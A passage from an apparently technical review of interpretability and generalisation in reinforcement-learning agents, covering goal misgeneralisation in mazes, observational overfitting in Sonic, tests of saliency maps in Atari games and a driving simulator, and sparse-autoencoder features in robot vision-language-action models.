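The difference between the coin and the cheese probably comes from training. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 block, heading for the corner brings the agent close, but it has to locate the cheese for the last few steps. The two networks trained with the smallest blocks didn't pursue cheese outside the top right region. The agent trained with coins over the last 20% of each level fits the same pattern. It would be useful to know whether the network trained with the cheese in a single square also has cheese channels. If it does,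 such channels can exist in an agent that doesn't pursue cheese.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and identifies channels that represent the path the agent is about to take. Earlier researchers had looked for the path with probes, small models trained to predict it from the network's activations. The probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the path, and editing the network based on the probes changed the agent's behaviour less than editing the path channels directly.

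### When two visual features fit the reward

In the corner maze and in CoinRun, the agent could have learned to pursue a place or a direction instead of the object. Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck but otherwise always went to the star, so it seemed to have learned to look for yellow.

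*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result, but found that changing only the random seed used in training could make an agent prefer the shape instead. The paper traces the preference to which of the image's red, green and blue values the agent happens to use to detect the object. A yellow object is bright in both red and green, and a red one only in red. A detector that uses the green values would therefore pick up the star and miss the red gem, while one that uses the red values would pick up both. "Looks for yellow" describes how the first detector behaves on these two objects, but might not describe how it behaves on a third.

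Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object and 96 trained on one object and then another. No agent ever had to choose between two objects in training. Each then played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects. To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave every object a score s and assumed that

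probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in the gem experiment. Each agent had only one training seed, so any single agent's preference could be an accident of the kind the 2023 paper found, but a pattern across 108 agents is harder to explain that way.

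The agents trained in two stages also kept some of their attraction to the colour or shape of the first object, even when the second object had neither. So an agent may still go towards something because of a reward it stopped receiving long ago. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone. They used a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. They fitted it to agents trained on one object, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. They did not examine the networks' internal features, so it is unknown whether the first object's features stay active in the network or whether the later layers keep responding to them.

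## A Sonic agent that relies on the timer and the scenery

It remained unclear whether the policies of CoinRun agents trained on few levels used the scenery. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a similar question with agents that play Sonic the Hedgehog. They suspected that an agent was relying on the timer in the corner of the screen, so they trained some agents with the timer hidden and others with only the timer visible.

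### Playing by the clock

The levels come from a benchmark that Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gotta Learn Fast*. The benchmark has 58 levels from three Sonic games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. Each game has several zones with their own textures and objects, and each zone has several acts with different layouts. Most test levels are new acts from training zones, so the agent has seen their textures and objects before but not their layouts. The reward is proportional to how far right Sonic gets, and reaching the end of a level earns 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

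Song and colleagues trained their agent until its reward reached 5,000, a little over half a level on this scale. They then made a saliency map that shows how much the network's output changes when small regions of the image are disturbed. The map highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and textures in the background.

An agent that saw only the scoreboard could also be trained to reach a reward of 5,000. Another experiment trained two standard convolutional networks with the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle, then measured their reward on the test levels.

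| Network | Test reward, normal training | Test reward, scoreboard hidden in training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 10.6% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the increases are about two and three times the usual variation.

An agent can play Sonic without seeing the character because every episode of a level starts from the same saved state. If it always acts the same way, it will be in roughly the same place after 12 seconds, and it can learn to jump at that moment. Nichol and colleagues tried to discourage this by randomly delaying some actions by one frame, but fixed sequences of actions still worked fairly well. They wrote a simple program that ignores the screen and increasingly repeats whichever sequences earned the most reward. With a million steps of practice on each test level, it averaged a score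 of 1,904, compared with 1,489 for a PPO agent that could see the screen.

However, the timer doesn't indicate which of the 47 levels the agent is in. The score and the number of rings Sonic has collected may help distinguish the levels, and running right earns some reward in all of them.

The scoreboard-only agent shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to do well in training, but not that an agent with the whole screen uses that information. The experiment with the black rectangle is better evidence. Hiding the scoreboard in training improved play on new levels, so the normal agents had probably learned something from the scoreboard that didn't carry over. But this experiment still compares different agents. A more direct test would be to change the time on one trained agent's screen while it plays. The 2019 paper also doesn't say whether the rectangle stayed in place during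 testing.

Even if hiding the timer caused the whole improvement, it closed only 2% to 3% of the gap between 5,000 in training and about 1,100 in testing. That comparison is rough because the test runs began at various points in the levels. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the unfamiliar layouts. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Procgen, says that agents struggled to generalise from Sonic's few training levels.

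The only evidence about the clouds is the saliency map and a plausible explanation. Song and colleagues' paper says the map suggests that background objects are important for training the agent, but their poster about the same work says it "shows agent has overfitted" to both the clock and the background. The map shows only that disturbing a cloud changes an output in that frame, and the 2019 paper doesn't say whether that output is the policy or the value estimate. Song and colleagues could have tested the claim by training an agent with the clouds painted out, as they did with the scoreboard.

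### Why clouds track progress

The explanation itself is sound. The game scrolls sideways to follow Sonic, so the background moves left on the screen as he runs right. If distant clouds move at a tenth of the speed of the ground, Sonic has run about 2,400 pixels by the time a cloud has moved 240 pixels left from where it was at the start of the level. Reward depends on the distance run, so a cloud's position is a good measure of how much reward the agent has collected.

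The scenery can also help the agent choose actions in a level it has played many times. At one point in Labyrinth Zone, Sonic has to go back left to make progress, a detour that takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. Nichol and colleagues point out that the reward gives no information about when to turn back. An agent that recognises the place from its scenery could remember what to do there.

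In another act of the same zone, similar clouds may drift over different ground, so an agent that bases its actions on a cloud's position would take them in the wrong places.

### The shared and level-specific parts of an observation

Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for an agent that overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. In their model, the agent sees

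observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of all the objects, and θ identifies the level. f produces the part of the observation that follows the same rule in every level, such as the player's character, monsters and items. g_θ produces the part that follows a different rule in each level, such as backgrounds and textures, and h combines the two into the observation. Since g_θ also depends on s, the scenery can carry information about progress.

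All levels in the model have the same rules and rewards, and differ only in g_θ. A policy that ignores the level-specific part of the observation therefore acts the same way in a given state in every level, and earns the same average reward in each. Its generalisation gap, the difference between its average reward on the training levels and on all levels, is zero.

Real Sonic levels also differ in layout, so ignoring the clouds wouldn't be enough to play new ones well. The model starts with the two parts already separated, but an agent gets a single image that doesn't indicate which pixels belong to which part.

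### Two policies that training can't tell apart

The problem already appears when the state is a single number s, say the distance to the right of a target. The agent picks a number a, which is added to s, and its cost is half the square of the result:

cost = ½(s + a)²

The right action is −s, which takes the agent exactly to the target. The agent observes two numbers, (s, c·s), where c depends on the level, and its policy multiplies them by two weights:

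a = w₁·s + w₂·c·s

In training, c is always +1, so the two numbers are identical. A policy with weights (−1, 0) uses only the first number and one with weights (−0.5, −0.5) uses both, but both policies choose −s. If s is 4, for example, both choose −4.

On a new level with c = −1, the agent observes (4, −4). The first policy still chooses −4, but the second chooses −2 + 2 = 0, so the agent stays where it is. A policy with weights (0, −1), which was also perfect in training, now chooses +4 and doubles the agent's distance from the target.

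These policies choose the same action in every state of the training level, so watching them there can't tell them apart. To find out which number a policy uses, a researcher has to look at its weights or change one number without changing the other.

Training doesn't favour the right policy either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much it affects the cost. With c = +1, both weights affect the cost equally, so they change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If both start at 0, training ends at (−0.5, −0.5). It would end at (−1, 0) only if the first weight started exactly 1 below the second. Song and colleagues prove more generally that gradient descent on one level can't remove the policy's dependence on the level-specific part.

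Adding a training level with c = −1 solves the problem in this example. The weights must now satisfy both w₁ + w₂ = −1 and w₁ − w₂ = −1, and only (−1, 0) does. When there are many irrelevant numbers, it takes more levels. For a state of n numbers, p irrelevant numbers and m training levels, their result for weights that start at zero simplifies to

expected cost on new levels = n(1 + nm/p) / (2(m + 1)²)

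With n = 10 and p = 1,000, the cost is about 1.26 after training on one level and 0.045 after ten, compared with 5 for an agent that does nothing. Random starting weights add error. The formula also assumes that the irrelevant parts of the training levels don't overlap, which is probably more favourable than real scenery.

### More scenery and larger networks

Song and colleagues then tried a version in which the agent acts over many steps. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant values, so four times as many would double the gap. Their formula for a single step doesn't predict this growth. They suggest that training over many steps tends to settle on worse solutions because the function being minimised no longer has such a simple shape.

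Larger networks often had smaller gaps. In the multi-step version, the researchers replaced the policy's single table of weights with several tables multiplied together. This doesn't allow any new policies, since the product is another single table, but it changes which policy training finds. Adding layers or widening them reduced the gap. In simulated control tasks with ten training levels, extra width or depth helped in several cases, depending on the task and the type of unit.

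They also built artificial images in which one half came from f and the other from g_θ. Three convolutional networks ranked in the same order on these images as they had on CoinRun, with NatureCNN worst, IMPALA better and a larger IMPALA best. To see how much each network could memorise, the researchers then showed it only the half from g_θ, much as they had shown the Sonic agent only the scoreboard. In one such test, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA two but not five, and the larger IMPALA could not memorise two.

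The difference between NatureCNN and IMPALA must come mainly from how their layers are arranged, because they are almost the same size, with about 600,000 and 622,000 adjustable numbers respectively. Size alone didn't guarantee good results in CoinRun either. Large networks designed for image classification scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the 100 levels they were trained on, but on new levels VGG-16 scored about 3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 about 6.5.

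The researchers tried to predict the gap from training alone, using measures based on the size of the weights and the policy's confidence in its actions. Measures that work for image classifiers had very little predictive power here.

### Steering agents away from the background

Later methods try to make agents depend less on scenery. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, randomly swap neighbouring positions in the network's last convolutional layer during training. The swaps make a rule that depends on a cloud's exact position unreliable, but they move features so little that a nearby enemy still appears nearby. Their agents generalised better to new Procgen levels than agents trained with other methods of this kind. But the swaps disturb every feature, so the improvement doesn't show that the original agents had relied on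 the background.

A more targeted method uses saliency maps in training. In *Look where you look!*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) start from a network that estimates Q(x, a), the future reward expected after taking action a when the observation is x. They find the pixels with the most influence on this estimate and make a mask m that keeps only those pixels. They then add a penalty for any difference the mask makes:

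penalty = [Q(x, a) − Q(x ⊙ m, a)]²

This pushes the network to base its estimate on the pixels it already relies on most. The network also learns to predict the mask from a copy of the image blended with an unrelated photograph.

The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agents trained with a fixed background and were then tested with videos in its place. In the harder test, the videos also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives average scores.

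| Training method | Original background | Harder video test | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (soft actor-critic) | 543 | 126 | 23% |
| With the penalty | 781 | 362 | 46% |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 375 | 40% |
| With both | 938 | 747 | 80% |

The best competing method scored 468 in the harder test. Some of the gain over the standard agent comes from learning the task better, since the full method also scored 73% higher on the original background. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because those agents did equally well on the original background. Adding the penalty doubled the score with videos.

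The penalty makes agents less sensitive to new backgrounds, but they may not have been using the old one. Suppose an agent observes (s, b), where b describes the background and is always 0 in training. With weights (−1, 0.3), it acts perfectly, and training never changes the 0.3 because it has no effect. If a video makes b equal to 5, the action is off by 1.5. The agent fails when the background changes, even though the background carried no information in training. The Sonic timer, however, does carry useful information in training.

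Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the first saliency maps being reasonably good. The Sonic agent's map highlighted the timer, so a mask based on that map might keep the timer and train the agent to rely on it even more.

Recent methods instead learn to separate the useful parts of an image from the rest. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) splits each observation into a task-relevant and a task-irrelevant representation and trains the policy only on the first, much like separating f from g_θ. *TaskSense* (2026) learns which regions matter for control. It averaged 490 on distracting backgrounds, compared with 397 for DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns to predict its surroundings, but it scored lower than DreamerV3 on ordinary backgrounds, 708 to 777. The distracting backgrounds were video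 frames drawn at random at every step, so they couldn't have contained any information about either agent's progress.

Another approach is to decide in advance what to hide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used an object detector to black out everything except the objects in Atari games. In Pong, agents trained on the full image scored the maximum of 21, but their score fell to −4.38 when the opponent stopped moving while the ball was heading towards the agent. The score of agents trained on masked images fell only from 21 to 20. The full-image agents had apparently been following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The mask leaves the paddle visible because it is an object, so the improvement can't come from hiding what those agents relied on. Blüml and colleagues think masking made it easier for the network to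 learn to follow the ball.

Masking can also hide something the agent needs. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river, and hitting the riverbank destroys the plane, but the mask treats the banks as background. Agents scored about the same with the river masked out (7,939) as with the full image (7,849). In a variant called Linear River, however, the masked agents scored 2,904 and the full-image agents 6,689. The masked agents had presumably memorised the usual course of the river, which would explain why they did worse only when the river changed.

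## Saliency maps of agents checked by changing the scene

After a saliency map of their Sonic agent highlighted the timer, Song and colleagues trained agents with the timer hidden. Most researchers who make such maps run no such follow-up. A few groups have moved, hidden or recoloured the objects a map highlights to test whether the agent depends on them as the map suggests.

### Blurring one patch at a time

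Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that later studies often use. They blur a small patch of the screen, run the network on the altered frame and record how much its output changes. Doing this at regular intervals across the frame gives a score for each patch. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen position and fades to 0 around it. The patch therefore comes from the blurred copy, and the rest of the frame stays as it was. The saliency of that position for the policy is

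S_policy = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences. If blurring the ball changes these numbers from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1), for example, the ball's position gets a score of ½. The score for the value function works the same way:

S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

A full map of an 80-by-80-pixel frame takes 256 altered frames, with one patch every five pixels. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

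Separate maps for the policy and value outputs are useful because they often differ. As a Breakout agent trained, its policy map came to highlight the ball and the paddle, while its value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent would tunnel through the bricks.

The scores can mislead, though. Squaring removes the sign, so a map can't show whether an object makes an action more or less likely. A score can also be high when the policy hasn't changed. If a blur adds 1 to the numbers for all six of Pong's actions, the score is 3, but the action probabilities don't change. The agents in this study also had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one, so a ball whose path is already in memory may score low even though the agent relies on it.

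### A cue with a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew what the map should show. They encoded a strong agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each Atari frame, then trained new agents to copy this expert. One group saw the real hints and could copy the expert by reading them, while a control group saw random hints and had to use the game itself.

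After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the agents with real hints from the control agents by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents with real hints and the game itself for the control agents.

This shows that the method can detect a strong dependence in a known place. The control group also shows that the method doesn't mark bright pixels at the top of the screen when the agent doesn't use them. But the hints were an easy case because they sat apart from everything else and gave the answer outright, so finding where the agent got its information also revealed what the information was. In an ordinary game, one object can be useful for several reasons, and several objects can carry the same information.

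The agents also learned by copying rather than from reward. In some frames, the maps of agents given real hints also marked the ball, so these agents may not have relied on the hints alone. Scrambling the hints while a trained agent played would have shown how much it needed them, but Greydanus and colleagues don't report this test.

In a test of whether the maps help people, 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, first without maps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the agent that read the hints fell from 15 without maps to 8 with them, while the number who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Because the maps always came second, part of the change could come from having a second look.

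Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps to explain agents when they didn't already know what the agents relied on. For an agent that played the racing game Enduro badly, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and they presumed that the agent was steering by the mountains. They didn't test this by repainting or removing the mountains.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

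Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. In one of those three, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside a path from training, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

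Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of any object. Moving an object in ToyBox produces a normal frame of a different situation, whereas blurring a patch produces a frame the game would never show.

The first test was about tunnels in Breakout. A player who knocks a narrow tunnel through the brick wall can send the ball behind the wall, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if this were true, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves.

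They shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but neither this nor mirroring the scene reproduced the original pattern. The strong highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, which is evidence against the agent having a general tunnel detector.

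But they measured only the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. The map would change in the same way for an agent that aims at tunnels only in the part of the wall where it usually digs them. Recording where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel was moved would have tested the claim about aiming more directly.

### Changing the score in Amidar

The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps nearly always highlighted the player's character and often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. The agent may have used the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. The game is deterministic, so the same actions lead to the same score at the same moment.

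Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games with each change. They measured how far the reward and the score's saliency departed from their values in a normal game, and correlated the two differences. A correlation near 1 would mean the score's saliency changed most when the reward changed most.

| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | Below 0.001 |
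| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | Below 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Nobody could have told from the maps which changes would do the most harm.

(The paper's text says that only one of these correlations is significant, but its own table has three. They are weak in any case. Even the largest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation, and some of that may come from the rule that a dead agent's saliency counts as zero while its reward stays at the last value.)

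The map was right to mark the score, because changing the score changed how the agent played. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, and the experiment doesn't fully settle this. The agent may have linked scores to places in the maze, or a display like 3,000 near the start of a game may have disturbed the network because it was unfamiliar.

The third test began with Atrey and colleagues' impression that enemies near the player were more salient, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, they found no consistent link between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency on maps made by masking whole objects. When they moved the enemies nearer and farther away, saliency still didn't change consistently with distance.

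The researchers say that the blur-based maps showed no link either, but figures in their appendix show that nearer enemies did tend to be more salient on those maps in ordinary play. The correlations between distance and salience ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was distinguishable from zero for only one of the five, and still weak (−0.13). Something else that varied with distance, such as the enemy's place in the maze, probably produced most of the correlation in ordinary play. As in Breakout, the researchers didn't measure the behaviour itself, so the agent may still have been good at avoiding nearby enemies.

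### The hidden opponent in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works against this predictable opponent.

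They didn't test this by changing the opponent or the ball's path. The agent's memory could also account for the map, because blurring the ball in one frame doesn't erase what the agent saw in earlier ones. After the winning shot, the map centred on the ball. Neither paddle could affect the outcome by then, so the ball had no bearing on which action was right.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) got more reassuring maps from other Pong agents. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope if the agents followed the ball and tried to send it past the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents could no longer return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

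This is because the opponent follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of its paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. An agent can therefore play well by matching the height of the opponent's paddle, and normal play would not reveal this.

A simple invented agent shows how a map can mark the right objects without revealing this. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

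½b + ½e

where b is the height of the ball and e is the height of the opponent's paddle. As long as b and e are equal, this is exactly where the ball is. Blurring either object changes the output, so a map correctly marks both. Now hide the opponent, and suppose the network treats the missing paddle as e = 0. If the ball is at 120, the agent moves to 60. It misses by 60 pixels, with a paddle that is only 16 pixels high.

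The map correctly shows that the ball affects the action, but the agent can't find the ball without help, and a viewer will probably assume that it can. The highlighted opponent is also ambiguous because the agent might use it to choose a shot or to work out where the ball is. Ordinary frames can't distinguish these uses because the ball and the opponent are almost always at the same height.

A network may also fail when the opponent is made invisible simply because the picture is unusual. That is a less likely explanation for the Pong agents of Blüml and colleagues, which did much worse when the opponent merely stopped moving.

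Delfosse and colleagues had discovered the problem using a different kind of agent. This agent receives a list of objects and their positions, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree. In one frame, the tree's action depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

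This form of explanation shows which quantity the agent compares, rather than just where something matters, as a saliency map does. It also made the problem easy to fix. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the new agents scored about the same in normal Pong (17.5, compared with 17.2 before) and could also play against an invisible opponent.

### How saliency changes during training

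Most of these studies look at a few frames from a finished agent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tracked maps throughout training and added up the saliency of each object. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. The figure for an object is

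h(object) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₖ(object)

where Rₖ is the share of unit k in the last hidden layer, and Rₖ(object) is the part of that unit's activity that the method traces back to the object's pixels. Beylier and colleagues call this the agent's attention to the object. They used the same 50 frames at every stage, so any change had to come from the network and not from the pictures.

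In their own version of Pong, the largest share of saliency went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to the agent's own paddle, at about the time play improved. The early share for the scores may mean little, because a network that has barely trained hasn't learned what matters, and an object's size and contrast can raise its share. The late rise for the agent's own paddle is more informative because it came with better play, though the timing doesn't show which caused the other.

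They also added a second ball to the game. In one variant it had no effect on reward, and in another the agent earned a reward for hitting it. In the first variant, saliency was mostly on the original ball, but some was still on the useless one. In the second variant, the extra ball had more saliency than the original.

To see whether this matched behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could hit either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball with the larger share, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. The reward alone could explain most of this, since it affects both what the network learns and what the agent does. The useless ball is better evidence of a match, because the maps marked it and the agents went for it in some trials, even though the reward gave them no reason to hit it.

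A test in Breakout gave the clearest support for the maps. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Two of these, DQN and QR-DQN, estimate the future reward of each action and pick the highest. The other two, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the others. The researchers then recoloured the bricks and measured

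Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

This is 0 if the agent earns as much as before and −1 if it earns nothing. It was close to −1 for the DQN and QR-DQN agents and near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, recolouring the score and a wall changed a similar number of pixels but did not harm any algorithm's agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had all reached about 400 points in normal play, so their scores did not predict QR-DQN's failure.

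These maps predicted which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. They don't show what the bricks contributed. They also start from the last hidden layer, which the actor and critic share in A2C and PPO, so they can't separate what matters to the policy from what matters to the value function.

### Removing the lines from a road

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, make saliency maps in another way, by training a second network to produce a mask for each frame. The mask m gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1 and has to meet two goals:

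π(s ⊙ m) ≈ π(s), with the sum of m as small as possible

Here s is the frame and π is the policy. The mask should hide as much of the frame as possible while leaving the agent's action almost unchanged, so the part that stays visible should be what the agent needs.

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked such a mask in Duckietown, a driving simulator. The car drives on the right side of a road with a white line along each edge and a yellow line down the middle. The mask marked all three lines. The researchers then removed one line at a time and let the trained agent drive, averaging the results over 100 random seeds.

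| Line removed | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| Middle yellow line | About the same as before |
| Left white line | Slightly lower |
| Right white line | Much lower |

The agent clearly needed the right line. The road always has the same width, so the position of that line determines where the other lines are, and the reward favours driving in the right-hand lane. Yang and colleagues call the agent's attention to the yellow line redundant.

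That conclusion holds for reward, but the mask was meant to preserve actions. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well and earn the same reward. If the yellow line causes the difference, a mask that must reproduce the exact steering has to include it. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. Their mask reproduced the agent's actions less closely on a road without the yellow line and more closely on a road with two extra yellow lines. They think the line helps to fix the car's exact position.

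So the yellow line may well affect the policy's output even though the agent gets as much reward without it. Yang and colleagues trained a different kind of mask, which only has to keep the reward the same. This mask marked the right white line, and the left one when no other line was in view. They suggest the two kinds of mask can complement each other, since one helps predict the agent's actions and the other shows what the agent needs to perform well.

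They also compared how well agents played Atari games when shown only the parts of the frame that a map marked. The table gives the average total reward.

| Map | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that preserves reward | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |
| Mask that preserves actions | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| Perturbing parts of the image | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradients | 820 | 836 | 298 |

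The two masks have an advantage here because they are trained to keep the agent working on masked frames. Still, the lower figures show that a region can strongly affect the output without containing everything the agent needs.

In a final experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a new agent on a road that never had a yellow line. The action-preserving mask still marked the yellow line. They take this as proof that the mask was wrong, reasoning that the line obviously played no part in this agent's decisions.

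That doesn't follow, because an agent can respond to something that training never taught it to ignore, as with the video backgrounds in the simulated control tasks. The line may therefore affect this agent's steering, as the mask indicates. Comparing the agent's steering on the same frames with and without the line would show whether it does.

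## Memorised and general features in robot policies

In 2026, several groups looked for features in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that control robot arms. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs arm movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, train it on robot recordings, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of them for one robot or group of tasks.

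The VLAs discussed here learned mainly by copying demonstrations, not from reward. They have no value function, and their training included no reward that a feature could predict. A feature in such a policy is spurious if its pattern correlates with the demonstrator's movements but the right movement doesn't depend on it. These studies can show whether a feature affects the policy's actions, but not which features training by reward would have produced.

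### Telling the two kinds apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" that produces the movements. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few features from a dictionary, on several layers of each model. They first averaged the activations for all the image patches and words at each time step into one vector.

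The recordings came from two collections, LIBERO and DROID. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with 1,693 episodes of 40 tabletop tasks in only about 20 visual environments. DROID shows real robots in many different places, and the researchers used a sample of 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions.

They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes. They call it memorised if it responds to a particular episode or scene, or to a narrow variant of a task. To sort thousands of features automatically, they calculated four numbers for each one:

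- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active
- onset count o, how many times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active
- peak a, its highest activation in an episode, averaged in the same way
- run length ℓ, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode

A grasp feature might switch on briefly several times in almost every episode, whereas a feature that recognises one kitchen might stay on throughout three episodes and off in all the others.

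The researchers then labelled 30 features by hand, 15 of each kind, and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ

A feature counts as general if this probability is above one half. Very few did.

| Model and data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (four backbone layers) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
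| π0.5, DROID (four backbone layers) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (five layers) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The formula matched the hand labels for all 30 LIBERO features when the researchers left out each one in turn, and a separate formula for DROID matched 96.7% of the labels. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded ambiguous features from the 30 and had partly relied on the same statistics to assign the labels.

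They also describe a feature that the formula gets wrong. Feature 1939 is active only in the first 20 steps of an episode, apparently because the robot starts in its "home" position. It appears in 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task. But it switches on just once per episode, so

s = −4.20 + 1.89 × 1.00 + 1.80 × 0.732 + 0.52 × 0.037 − 0.36 × 0.127 ≈ −1.02

This gives a probability of 0.27, so the feature counts as memorised. Even if the feature appeared in every episode, its average peak would have to rise from 0.037 to about 1 for it to count as general. A feature for something that happens once per episode can therefore almost never count as general under this formula.

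A DROID feature for grasping lids has a similar problem. It responds to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes, but lids are rare in the data and the feature stays on for nearly the whole episode. Swann and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated the number of general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three measures to their four and uses them to compare VLAs with models that also predict future images.

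### Small fine-tuning sets

Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small robot datasets increases memorisation. They base this on the share of general features, which was lowest for LIBERO-Goal, higher for all of LIBERO and highest for DROID. This would fit the CoinRun results, where agents trained on more levels had more interpretable features.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because LIBERO and DROID have different formulas. The one for DROID is

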